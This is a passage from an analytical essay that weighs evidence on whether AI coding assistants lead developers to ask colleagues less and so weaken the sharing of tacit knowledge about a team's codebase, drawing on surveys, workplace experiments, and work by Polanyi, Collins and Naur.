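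Whether colleagues could see the AI conversation mattered much more. In half of the AI scenarios the worker used the assistant privately, and in the other half in a shared workspace visible to colleagues. Help-seeking was 0.31 points higher in the shared workspace. Combined with the average drop of 0.24 points, this implies that help-seeking fell by roughly 0.39 points when people used AI privately and by only 0.09 when they used it in view of colleagues.

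Participants gave several reasons. Colleagues could already see the background, so nobody had to explain the problem from scratch. They could also see that the person had made an effort before asking, and the person was spared the awkwardness of admitting to having used AI. A developer who has spent an hour with an assistant on the payment timeouts could bring a colleague into the conversation, but the colleague would have to read the whole exchange to find the question. Chow and colleagues also warn that shared workspaces could overload the people whose help is most in demand. The scenarios assumed that people would work in such a space, but someone who fears looking incompetent may prefer not to.

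The experiment is limited evidence about developers. It measured what people thought they would do, and only 17% of them worked in software development. Chow and colleagues recruited people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so the drop may be smaller among sceptics. The statements were about feedback on a task, whereas the developer with the payment problem needs information about the bank. Two of the three statements, on valuing and incorporating feedback, could be true of somebody who never asks for it.

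The order of the scenarios is a smaller concern. Everyone began with a scenario without AI, and ratings fell slightly as people worked through the ten. The analysis adjusts for a steady decline, which would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.24 points. But if people rate the first scenario of any series more generously, this adjustment would not fully correct for that.

Chow and colleagues also describe non-managers' relationships as more vulnerable to AI, because non-managers reported less help-seeking than managers did. That comparison used only the scenarios with AI and included just 21 managers. Managers may be more willing to involve colleagues with or without AI.

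### What people say and what they leave behind

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Developers who miss office conversation may overestimate the change, while those who like to think of themselves as good teammates may underestimate it. Records of what developers did would avoid both errors, and software teams produce many records.

LeadDev's *AI-coding agents kill team collaboration* (2026) reports that 79% of pull requests made with coding agents were reviewed and modified by the same person, and that most projects saw almost no collaborative use of agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests had been examined only by the responsible developer. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but both suggest that a lot of work with agents is solitary.

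But neither figure counts the questions developers ask. A developer may talk to three colleagues about the bank before setting an agent to work, then review the result alone, and the pull request won't record those conversations. Agarwal and colleagues also found a lot of solitary work among human-written pull requests. Code review records, though good evidence of who reviews code, are therefore weak evidence of who asks whom for help.

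A better test would track the questions in teams' chat channels before and after they adopted AI assistants, and compare them with the questions in teams that adopted the assistants later. It would still miss questions asked in person or on a call. The 30 developers' responses during their working days are closer to a record of behaviour than survey answers are, because the developers had little time to forget what had happened or revise their accounts of it. But each developer took part for at most 12 days, which is too short to observe a change in habits.

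Developers probably ask colleagues less than they would without AI. Half of the surveyed developers say they now ask AI some of the questions they used to ask colleagues, people who used to answer questions have noticed fewer of them, and an experiment that didn't depend on memory found a drop in willingness to ask. Nobody has measured the size of the drop in questions, but the survey on interruptions and the many people who report no change suggest that it varies a lot between teams.

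### The questions that have moved

Developers take some kinds of questions to AI more than others. In the survey of 131 developers, 71% turned to AI for how to implement an algorithm, 60% for breaking a task into parts and 59% for brainstorming options. By contrast, 65% turned to colleagues to clarify business logic or requirements (what the software should do and why), and 50% to find out how something had been done before. They also valued hearing several points of view from colleagues, because AI tended to give them a single combined answer.

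Other studies found a similar division. Anthropic's employees asked Claude routine questions and asked colleagues about matters that were complex, strategic or dependent on context. Two of the SAP developers complained that AI lacked knowledge of the business. The large drop for brainstorming in Chow and colleagues' experiment also fits the survey, where brainstorming was one of the main things developers used AI for.

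This is fairly good news for teams, because a developer who asks how to sort a list learns little about the team's own software, whether a colleague or an AI answers.

But developers are also taking questions about their team's own code to AI. At Anthropic, 42% of those surveyed used Claude daily to help them understand existing code. Before assistants could read a codebase, developers had to work out the answers alone or find somebody who knew. Half of the surveyed developers went to colleagues to learn how something had been done before, but one would hope that nearly all would do so for that kind of history, which includes the late payments.

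Some of Anthropic's engineers worried that relying on Claude would make them lose the skills they need to supervise it. One engineer no longer explored all the settings of a new tool, and so had to ask AI about things they used to be able to recall immediately when talking with team-mates. If that becomes common, developers will have less to tell each other, and asking a colleague will be less useful. Some engineers occasionally did a task without Claude to stay in practice. Others were unconcerned, and one thought the lost skills would come back if they were ever needed.

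Dividing questions into general and local also assumes that developers can tell which kind they have. "What are we supposed to do when a customer cancels halfway through a payment?" is plainly about business logic, and most developers would ask a colleague. "How do I resend a payment request after a timeout?" looks like a question about a standard technique, which most would now take to an assistant. But the answer depends on how one bank behaved several years ago, and a developer who didn't already know about that incident couldn't tell from the wording that this was a question for a colleague.

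Before AI, a developer with a question that looked general but had a local answer had to ask somebody, and might have reached the right person by accident. Such questions are therefore the most likely to go to the assistant without anyone noticing a loss. No study has counted them, and a survey could hardly do so, because developers would report them as ordinary technical questions.

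## What tacit knowledge of a codebase is

The word "tacit" usually suggests knowledge that people can't put into words, but here it also covers what developers know about their code and haven't taken the trouble to write down. The colleague who remembers the late payments, for example, could explain them in one sentence. An AI assistant has a much better chance of picking up this kind of knowledge than the kind that may be impossible to write down.

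### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a completely wrong idea of how they do it.

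Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to one thing while relying on their awareness of others. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and will miss the ball if he looks at the bat instead. Similarly, we recognise a friend's face at a glance, but almost any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Witnesses could put together a likeness from a British police file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features, but even that likeness was only one clue among others.

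Polanyi accepts that analysing a skill can help in teaching it, but points out that learners still have to discover for themselves how to put the pieces together, which their teacher can't tell them.

A reviewer who senses that a change looks wrong before finding the fault has this kind of knowledge. The colleague who remembers the incident has a different kind, because they could easily tell the others about the late payments but haven't.

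### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's term covered several different things. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a book from 2010, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that somebody else needs to know.
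- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. The rules for using a language are an example.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins explains that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do this for collective knowledge. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but it can't judge how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable, because that depends on the society the baker works in.

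Relational knowledge can still be hard to get. In the 1970s, Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser. Collins and Thorne (2026) recount in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that people working from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy component, about the size of a car battery, on the bench. The laser then failed because the wire from that component to the electrode was too long. Scientists who had spent time with a group whose laser worked copied its arrangement, with the component mounted upside down just above the electrode, and could succeed without knowing why the position mattered. People only later understood the reason and wrote it down.

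According to Collins, relational knowledge seems just like the other kinds until someone explains it, because people can get it only by spending time with those who have it. A developer new to a codebase therefore can't tell which of the things they don't know would be easy to write down.

Most tacit code knowledge is probably relational. The late payments are a clear case, because the colleague doesn't know that anyone is about to change how the shop handles timeouts, and the developer doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Very little tacit code knowledge is in the body, but some is collective, such as a team's sense of when a quick workaround is acceptable or how cautious to be with customers' money. Deciding what to do about late payments depends partly on this collective knowledge, because the team has to weigh the risk of losing a sale against the risk of charging someone twice.

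### A program as a theory

Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

Naur calls this understanding a theory, in a sense taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur lists three things that programmers with the theory of a program can do, each of which he thinks requires more than any documentation contains:

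1. They can explain how the program relates to the world, including which real activity each part of the code corresponds to.
2. They can explain why each part of the program is as it is.
3. When somebody wants the program to do something new, they can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so how best to fit it in.

A developer with the theory of the shop's payment code would know what a timeout means at the bank's end, and why the shop waits ten seconds rather than thirty. If someone proposed a nightly job to resubmit failed orders, the developer would see at once that it could charge customers twice, even though the job looks nothing like the retry.

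Naur's case against documents rests mainly on this ability to see similarities. He thinks nobody can reduce it to criteria, just as nobody can for recognizing faces, tunes or the taste of wine. A document's author can list the cases they thought of, but can't specify everything that will later turn out to be relevantly similar. Documents also can't fully justify a design. They may cite a rule the programmers followed, but somebody had to judge that the rule suited the situation, and Naur holds that such judgements ultimately rest on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge.

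His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group received the annotated code, full documentation, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several of its major proposals, the second group overlooked facilities already built into the compiler and added patches that would have ruined its simple structure. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had accumulated around it that it no longer did any good.

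Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even though the program may keep running and producing useful results. People notice only when they need to change it and nobody can do so intelligently. To keep a program alive, new programmers have to work closely with those who already have the theory. Naur thinks a new team cannot rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and would usually do better to throw the code away and solve the problem afresh.

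This evidence comes from experience, not a controlled study, and the loss is rarely so complete. If the one colleague who remembers the late payments leaves the shop, the team still understands most of its software, but it has lost a small part of the theory and won't notice until somebody changes the wrong thing.

### What does not count as tacit code knowledge

Good developers know many other things that help them with a codebase, and a simple test can distinguish each from tacit code knowledge.

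*General programming skill* is knowledge that would still be useful at a company with completely different code, such as knowing that it is dangerous to repeat a payment request. Knowing how this bank behaves would help only if the new employer used it too. Some general skill, such as a feel for suspicious code, is tacit in Polanyi's sense, but it isn't knowledge of a particular codebase.

A question tests *knowledge of a library*, which is ready-made code that many programs share, if a stranger who uses the same library could answer it. Suppose the shop's payment library automatically resends requests by default, but the team turned that feature off. Thousands of outsiders may know about the feature, but only the team knows why it turned the feature off.

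A fact about a codebase is *documented* if a newcomer could find it without asking a colleague. A comment about late payments beside the code that sets the timeout would meet this test. A note in a forgotten folder is a borderline case, because somebody wrote it down but a newcomer would be unlikely to find it.

### Whether an AI assistant could recover it

If most tacit code knowledge is merely unwritten, or written where nobody looks, an assistant that reads the code, its history and the team's messages might recover most of it. This is a serious objection to the idea that developers need to get this knowledge from colleagues. Even if nobody recorded the lesson of the late payments, the incident may have left customer complaints, refunds and a chat message such as "bank says it went through after all". Hardly any developer would read years of messages before changing how the software handles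 a timeout, but a coding agent could search them in minutes.

Similarly, LeadDev's *The 2026 engineer paradox* (2026) gives the example of retry code that looks overly cautious for reasons an AI model hasn't been given. But the code's strangeness can prompt an agent to look up the change that introduced it and read whatever the developers wrote about it at the time. Barn and Clark, discussing Naur's view, hold that people must be able to state a program's theory independently of the program. If so, people could presumably write it down for an assistant to read.

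Naur would probably reply that these records are still only text, and that only someone with the theory can see which of them matter for a new change. This was more convincing in 1985, when computers mostly followed rules that people had written out. Language models learn from examples, and can recognise similarities without anyone stating the criteria. Many of Anthropic's engineers use Claude every day to understand existing code, which would make little sense if reading code could convey nothing of its theory. The compiler example is also somewhat less convincing now. The documentation discussed at length the facilities that the second group overlooked, so the group's difficulty was in using a large body of text, which agents do well.

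But Naur also warned that a team trying to revive a dead program may end up with a different theory from the original one, and this applies to agents too. An agent asked why the shop waits ten seconds for the bank can probably give a sensible reason, but if the real reason isn't in the records, the developer may not realise that the answer is a guess. If the colleague sorted out the incident by phone and left no record connecting the refunds with late payments, even a perfect reader might not work out what happened.

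Collins and Thorne, writing about science, raise two further difficulties that also apply to software. One is that people tend to share knowledge in conversation before anyone writes it down. Because people keep learning, the written record is always somewhat behind. A model with access to everything written about last year's incidents may have no record of the odd behaviour that two developers discussed over lunch.

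The other is that readers need to know what to take seriously. Collins once sent some physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. They chose not to follow it up, for reasons that were mostly tacit, such as the paper's style and never having heard of the journal. Reading a team's messages takes the same kind of judgement. If somebody wrote three years ago that the bank had "fixed the timeout thing", colleagues may remember that the message was about a different problem. An agent could take it at face value and conclude that retries are now safe.

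Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack access to experts' spoken discussions, but they count emails and texts between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation. A company that lets an agent read its internal messages therefore gives it some of the discussion that Collins and Thorne say models lack. The agent will get far more from a remote team that discusses nearly everything in writing than from a team that shares an office.

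For current agents, then, the objection is largely right about knowledge that has left traces, while Naur's position is stronger where there are no traces or the traces mislead. How much knowledge falls into each group is unknown. Researchers could measure this by collecting facts that only a team's longest-serving developers know and checking how many an agent with full access could recover, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

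### Knowing whom to ask

When a fact exists only in a colleague's memory, other developers can use it only if they know which colleague to ask. They rely on the team's transactive memory, its shared sense of who knows what. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives the example of someone who finds the candles in a blackout by asking their partner where they are. Each partner roughly knows what the other knows, so neither has to remember everything.

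They tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people stayed with their partner and others were paired with a stranger, and each pair studied 64 facts on subjects such as food, history and television without discussing them. When pairs could divide the work as they liked, couples remembered an average of 31.4 facts between them and strangers 27.6. When the researchers told each person which subjects to remember, strangers managed 30.1 but couples only 23.8. The instructions probably disrupted a division of labour the couples already had. The couples' advantage without instructions was only just statistically significant, and the drop with instructions was clearer.

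Knowing whom to ask is a separate kind of knowledge, because a developer may sit next to the person who remembers the late payments and never think to ask them. Much of this knowledge is unwritten. A staff directory may list who is responsible for payments now, but not who was on duty during the incident. People update their idea of who knows what partly by noticing who dealt with something first, longest or most recently. Developers can also learn this by asking the wrong person, who may send them to the right one. A developer who gets a satisfactory answer from an AI assistant isn't redirected in this way.

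Faraj and Sproull (2000), in *Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams*, studied 69 software teams. Teams performed better if they knew where their expertise was, knew where they needed it and could apply it, even when the analysis controlled for how much expertise they had. The study examined each team at only one point in time, so it can't establish that coordinating expertise caused the better performance.

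### How few people hold it

The truck factor, or bus factor, is a measure of how widely a team's knowledge is spread. It is the smallest number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before a project was in serious trouble.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it from the recorded history of 133 popular projects on GitHub. They first gave each developer a score for each file they had worked on:

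score = 3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*)

Here *FA* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not, *DL* is the number of changes they made to it, and *AC* is the number of changes other people made. Creating a file therefore counts for about as much as seven later changes. A developer counted as an author of a file if their score was at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file. The program then removed developers one at a time, starting with the one who was an author of the most files, until fewer than half the files had an author left. The truck factor was the number of developers removed.

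The truck factor was 1 for 34% of the projects and 2 for another 31%. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest, at 57. The estimates can depend heavily on which files are included. When the researchers left out thousands of short installation recipes from Homebrew, a tool for installing software, its truck factor fell from 250 to 2.

LeadDev describes this study as finding that 65% of the projects would be in serious trouble if one or two people left. The projects' developers were less sure. Among those who gave a clear answer, 84% agreed at least partly that the people the study named were the main developers, but only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them. Two projects had already survived the loss of their only key author. A developer on one credited thorough documentation and colleagues ready to explain the rules to newcomers. All the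 projects were public, and some could recruit from a large community of volunteers, which most company teams cannot do.

More importantly, writing code and knowing about it are different. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that the real concern was the loss of institutional memory, which no automatic system could measure unless all of a project's communication was public. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) warns that a count based on code changes can overlook a senior engineer who knows more about the project than anyone else. Such a count would also overlook the shop's colleague if they learned about the late payments from dealing with angry customers rather than from writing the payment code.

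AI makes the measure even less reliable. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that authorship used to be reasonable evidence of understanding because people generally had to understand code, at least briefly, to write it. Now a developer can merge a module that an agent wrote, and the record will look the same whether they studied it or never read it. Wheeler concludes that truck factors for such code are meaningless and that no adjustment can fix them.

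That claim is too strong. People could always add code they didn't understand, for instance by copying it from the web. Doing so is easier now, but that doesn't mean authorship and understanding have become unrelated. A developer who has spent a week directing an agent's work on a module probably still knows it better than a colleague who has never opened it. Wheeler presents no new data, but proposes to test the claim by checking whether truck factors still predict how well teams deal with incidents. A full test would also need a way to measure a whole team's understanding, which doesn't exist yet.

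### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a team has merged and the code its members understand. Wheeler credits the term to a September 2025 blog post by Gorman. The term is modelled on technical debt, an older name for shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes harder. With comprehension debt, the code may be good, but somebody will have to work out what it does before they can safely change it.

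Wheeler treats "comprehension debt" and "cognitive debt" as names for much the same thing, citing a 2026 article by Storey on the shift from technical debt to cognitive debt. Researchers at MIT had already used "cognitive debt" in 2025 for what people may lose by having AI help write their essays. That meaning is closer to the worry that individuals' skills will decline, so "comprehension debt" is the clearer term for gaps in a team's understanding of its code.

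Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026), in *At What Cost?*, connect this with the decline in questions to colleagues. They fear that if developers learn about their software mainly through separate conversations with AI, teams will find it harder to keep a shared understanding of why it is designed the way it is. Their position paper has no data on whether this is happening.

A team can have comprehension debt even if everyone can read its code. Every developer at the shop could explain each line of the retry, but they would not understand it by Naur's standard, because none of them would connect it with what the bank does. The debt can also grow when nobody merges anything. When the colleague who remembers the incident leaves, the team will understand less of its existing payment code.

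## What developers learn from colleagues' help

The argument's second premise is that colleagues' help passes on tacit code knowledge. For example, other developers can find out about the late payments by asking the colleague who remembers them, as long as that colleague still works at the shop.

### What can pass in one exchange

When the developer asks whether the shop could just resend payments that time out, the colleague can simply say no and tell them to check with the bank first. That answer prevents the mistake in this change. If the colleague also explains why, the developer can recognise the same danger in code that looks quite different.

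The colleague might also describe the incident, including when it happened and who at the bank looked into it. A developer who knows only the rule can't judge whether it still applies once the bank has replaced its systems, but with this history they can call the bank and check.

Colleagues can also correct the question. When the developer asks whether to resend payments, somebody who knows the codebase may first point out that the shop really needs a way to find out what happened to a payment that timed out.

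The colleague also learns that someone who has never heard of the late payments is about to change how the shop handles timeouts. That gives the colleague a reason to write the lesson down, or at least to look out for the pull request.

Zieris and Prechelt (2021), in *Explaining Pair Programming Session Dynamics from Knowledge Gaps*, analysed 26 recordings from nine companies of pair programming, in which two developers work together on one computer. The pairs mostly dealt with gaps in their understanding of their own system. If one partner understood the system better, they closed that gap first and only then shared general knowledge of software development.

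This evidence supports the premise most directly because it concerns what working developers tell each other. But understanding a system is broader than tacit code knowledge, since it includes a lot that anyone could learn by reading the code. Two people who share a computer for hours also tell each other far more than two who exchange a few messages.

Zieris and Prechelt divide sessions into episodes, each about one topic that somebody needs to know about. In lecture slides from Freie Universität Berlin, where both worked, an episode is "pull" when a developer asks and "push" when a developer explains. Developers can also work out something new, together or alone. Explaining unprompted is especially useful for tacit code knowledge, because developers often don't know they lack it. When asked about timeouts, the colleague can also bring up the late payments.

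People pass on some knowledge without putting it into words. According to the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, people learn a great deal by watching others. They notice what somebody does, remember it, and try it themselves if they see a reason to. A developer sitting beside the colleague might see them look up a timed-out payment in the bank's records before touching any code, a habit the colleague would never think to mention. In *Faster, But Not Smarter*, Isik, Khan and Li (2025) planned to use focus groups to examine how AI assistants affect each stage of this learning in development teams, but they have no findings yet.

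### Engineers who sat near their teammates

The best evidence that contact with colleagues makes developers better at their jobs comes from a large American online retailer. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais followed its software engineers from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams at headquarters sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. A team's arrangement often depended on whether a nearby desk was free when somebody joined.

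When the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked from home, teams that had shared a building lost much more contact than teams that were already apart. If sitting together had helped, the difference between them should then have shrunk. Emanuel and colleagues looked for this in 174,014 code review comments that engineers received on 29,809 changes.

While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9% more comments per change than engineers on two-building teams. After the offices closed, the gap was 7.1%. Comparing the same engineers before and after, the researchers estimate that losing proximity to teammates cut comments by 18.3%, or about one and a half per change. The drop came entirely from teammates. Comments from people outside the team showed no such pattern, so one-building teams were probably not just doing work that needed more discussion.

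As far as the records show, people who sat together both talked more and wrote more. Engineers on one-building teams asked 48% more follow-up questions in their reviews, but that is only about one extra question for every eight changes. The lost comments were also better than average. The researchers hired outside engineers to rate a sample of comments, then trained a model to rate the rest. By the model's estimates, the number of comments that were helpful, explained their reasoning or were likely to change the code fell by 21–23%.

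Better feedback could improve code simply because reviewers catch more errors. To test whether engineers had also learned from the feedback, Emanuel and colleagues examined code written while everybody was at home and getting similar amounts of it. Engineers who had sat with their whole team before the offices closed were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that the firm undid the change at once. They were also 2.4 points less likely to add files that somebody later deleted. Engineers who had spent more months on a one-building team wrote better code.

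These long-run results are less secure than the ones on feedback. The firm's data on code quality begin only in December 2020, so nobody can check whether the two groups initially wrote equally good code. The gap in bugs is surprisingly large, given that only 3.5% of all changes had a bug of this kind. Some of the gap may come from differences between the engineers that the analysis missed.

A second comparison supports the finding that proximity improves code, but it doesn't show that the improvement lasts. When the firm began requiring three days a week in the office, engineers whose teammates were all in the same city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs than those with distant teammates. Among engineers new to the firm, the difference was 2.7 percentage points.

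Other employers seem to have valued what the engineers had learned. During the closures, 1.2% of those from one-building teams left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of those from two-building teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the first group and about a sixth of the second had left. The retailer paid both groups similarly. In their 2023 abstract, Emanuel and colleagues had instead reported that proximity held back pay rises at first and increased them later.

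Another company has no use for the history of the retailer's payment code, so at least part of what these engineers learned was general skill. The difference in departures was largest among young engineers, and being new to the firm had no effect on it. Emanuel and colleagues think being new had no effect because newcomers get more feedback that is useful only at that firm. If so, some of the feedback to newcomers probably contained tacit code knowledge, but nobody sorted the comments to find out.

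Review comments are also hard to use as evidence about unwritten knowledge, because a comment is a written record that a coding agent can find later. The knowledge most at risk is what people share in conversations at their desks, which the study could not observe.

### Sales agents with a reason to talk

In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) tested whether getting people to ask each other for advice makes them better at their work. They ran a four-week experiment with 653 agents at a company that sells television, phone and internet services to people who call in. They assigned each sales team to one of four groups and gave every agent a partner.

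In one group, partners received worksheets for talking through their most difficult calls and writing down each other's advice. They could then meet again over a free lunch. Pairs in a second group had no meetings but could earn rewards for raising their joint sales. A third group had both the meetings and the rewards. In the control group, the company only displayed each pair's results.

Compared with the control groups, revenue per call rose by 24% in the group with meetings and by 13% in the group with rewards alone. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, agents who had attended meetings, with or without rewards, were still selling 18–21% more, but the gain from rewards alone had disappeared. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* reports average gains of more than 15% from the meetings.

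The lasting gains suggest that agents learned something and didn't just work harder for a month. Weak sellers with strong partners improved most, as one would expect if they were sharing knowledge.

The worksheets give some idea of what that knowledge was. Between 72% and 82% of them contained practical know-how, such as how to deal with problems in customers' credit checks. Like the lesson about the late payments, this know-how is close to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

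But sales tips are easier to pass on in a scheduled meeting. An agent takes about 62 calls a week, so they can soon use almost any good tip and find out whether it works. A codebase may hold thousands of odd facts, most of which a given developer will never need. A colleague who was asked for general advice over lunch would have no reason to mention the bank. In software, colleagues often think of the right fact because someone asks them about a specific problem.

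The experiment also casts doubt on how much people learned from each other before anyone intervened. The agents already worked in the same offices. They said they knew who the best sellers were and that help from them would raise their own sales, yet many had not asked for it. One mentioned an "intimidation factor" and said the meetings had been an excuse to talk to one of the company's best agents. In Freeman News' *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange*, Sandvik concluded that open offices and communal spaces aren't always enough, and that managers have to take deliberate steps. Sitting together may well increase help, as it did at the retailer, and still leave most of what people know unshared.

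### What the helper gains and gives up

Helping takes time, and at the retailer it considerably reduced senior engineers' output. While the offices were open, senior engineers on one-building teams made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the main codebase than those on two-building teams. The typical engineer made about two a month. The difference disappeared once everyone worked from home. When the researchers presented this at the firm, one senior engineer called it "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home, but had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

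In the sales experiment, strong sellers neither gained nor lost sales of their own by helping weak partners, but they improved when paired with another strong seller. They seem to have learned only from people who were already good.

Developers can learn from less experienced colleagues, because someone who knows a codebase well may know less about programming than a newcomer to it. Zieris and Prechelt (2018) found in *Observations on Knowledge Transfer of Professional Software Developers during Pair Programming* that even experts need to exchange knowledge to work well together. When one partner knows the system and the other has more general programming skill, each can teach the other.

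*Managing Power Gaps as an Element of Pair Programming Skill* (Ververs, Berger and Prechelt, 2025) describes such a pair. A developer was introducing a newcomer to the company in their first week, but the newcomer knew more about Java, the language they were using, and soon took the lead. When offered the keyboard back, the developer declined, saying the work was already at the limits of what they knew. The developer had a good opportunity to learn, but it isn't clear that they took it.

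The most useful thing a helper learns for code review may be where other people get stuck. A colleague who has answered three questions this month about timeouts in the payment code knows to read the next change to that code carefully. If developers ask an assistant instead, the colleague doesn't get that warning. None of these studies measured this benefit, so its size is unknown.

### Human help and Copilot's help compared

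*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources of help. The researchers randomly assigned 19 computer science students to work either in pairs without AI (six pairs) or alone with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant (seven people). Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. The Copilot users had no one to talk to, so the researchers asked them to think aloud.

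Welter and colleagues then divided the recordings into episodes, adapting the framework of Zieris and Prechelt. An episode starts when someone expresses a need for knowledge or begins to share some, and it can end in five ways:

- **Assimilation:** the person understands, and perhaps repeats the point in their own words.
- **Trust:** they accept the help without fully understanding it ("If Copilot says so, it'll be right").
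- **Gave up:** they abandon the attempt, often out of frustration.
- **Lost sight:** they get sidetracked and never return to the question.
- **Unnecessary:** they decide that they don't need to know.

Pairs averaged 35 episodes a session and Copilot users 18, but a pair has two people who can each need to know something, so the per-person figures are nearly equal, at 17.5 and 18. The topics differed more clearly. With Copilot, 84% of episodes concerned the code they were writing, while pairs talked more about other things, such as the task itself and the programming language.

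The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as large with Copilot as with pairs. One in eight of the pairs' episodes ended because the pair lost sight of the question, which hardly ever happened with Copilot. If trust counts as success, Copilot users' success rate was 12 percentage points higher. But someone who accepts an answer without understanding it has learned little that would help them review code later. The share of episodes that ended in understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

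The method may also exaggerate how often Copilot users took things on trust. People naturally reply "I get it" when a partner explains something, but a person thinking aloud has no one to say it to. One researcher classified all the episodes, although four others checked a sample. Nobody tested what the students remembered afterwards.

Copilot has changed a lot since then. The version in the study ran on Codex, a model from 2021, and suggested code as people typed. It had no chat window, so the students couldn't easily ask why it had suggested something, and they didn't have the short question-and-answer exchanges that were common in pairs. Even so, some students learned something from it that they hadn't asked about. Most had forgotten that their code needed a command to save each change to the database. After Copilot suggested this step in one function, they realised that the others needed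 it too.

The experiment's main limitation for studying tacit code knowledge would remain even with a newer assistant. All the students were new to the password manager, so no partner knew its history and could pass it on. Welter and colleagues suspect that Copilot would pass on less tacit knowledge in a company whose information it can't see, but their experiment could not test this.

### When colleagues' help teaches little

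At the retailer, managers asked senior engineers to explain the reasons for their suggestions so that others could learn from reviews. Outside engineers who rated the comments found that only 51% gave reasons. Most of the rest were presumably useful, but they told the author what to change without explaining why. Some of the sales agents' worksheets contained no knowledge, only encouragement such as "stay positive". A dependent request will also often get only a fix.

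Explaining is also a skill. In *On knowledge transfer skill in pair programming*, Zieris and Prechelt (2015) found that good developers don't automatically have it, and that some pairs pass on knowledge much more efficiently than others. The more efficient pairs explain one thing at a time, finish each topic before moving on, and clear up difficult points in stages.

Too much explanation can be as bad as too little. Ververs and colleagues analysed 21 recorded sessions at five German companies and interviewed developers at four others. In one session, two developers needed to choose a function to check that a list of results was correct. One explained the options at length, while the other interrupted, changed the subject and scrolled through the editor's suggestions. At one point the listener asked what the first developer had been about to say, and got another lecture. The listener then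 picked a less suitable function without admitting that they hadn't followed the explanation.

*A Grounded Theory on the Teacher and Student Roles in Pair Programming* (Ververs, Lam and colleagues, 2025) explains this by a "power gap", the feeling that one's partner has more say in the work. It usually begins with a difference in knowledge and grows when the more knowledgeable partner lectures, belittles the other or takes over the keyboard. The other partner then says less, or hides what they don't know. This can become a vicious circle that harms both the learning and the code. The people with the most to learn are therefore the most likely to stop asking. Both papers draw on recordings chosen for what they could reveal, so they can't show how common such sessions are.

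These failures make the premise much weaker than the example of the late payments suggests, but they don't refute it, because nobody claims that every answer teaches something. A developer who asks a colleague a question gains tacit code knowledge only if the colleague has it, recognises that it matters, and takes the time to explain it in a way the developer can follow. No study has measured how often all this happens.

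This kind of help is probably less common in teams whose members rarely meet, and such teams were common before AI assistants could answer questions about a codebase. At the retailer, a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states apart. Having even one distant teammate reduced feedback between people who shared a building by 14.5%, perhaps because the whole team then held its meetings online. By the time the offices reopened, only a quarter of the engineers at headquarters were on teams based entirely there. Developers who turn to an assistant lose little if their colleagues had already stopped explaining things to each other.

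## What developers learn from an AI assistant's help

The argument's third premise is that an AI assistant passes on less tacit code knowledge than a colleague does. This could be true for two reasons. The assistant may not have the knowledge, because nobody wrote down what happened with the late payments. Or it may have the knowledge, but developers may learn less from its answers than from a colleague's. The first reason depends on a team's records. The second is about learning, which researchers have studied in several experiments where people worked with or without AI and then had to work without it.

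### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 developers on Trio, a Python library. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as continuing other work while it waits for a reply. All the developers had more than a year of Python experience and used it at least weekly, but none had used Trio. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

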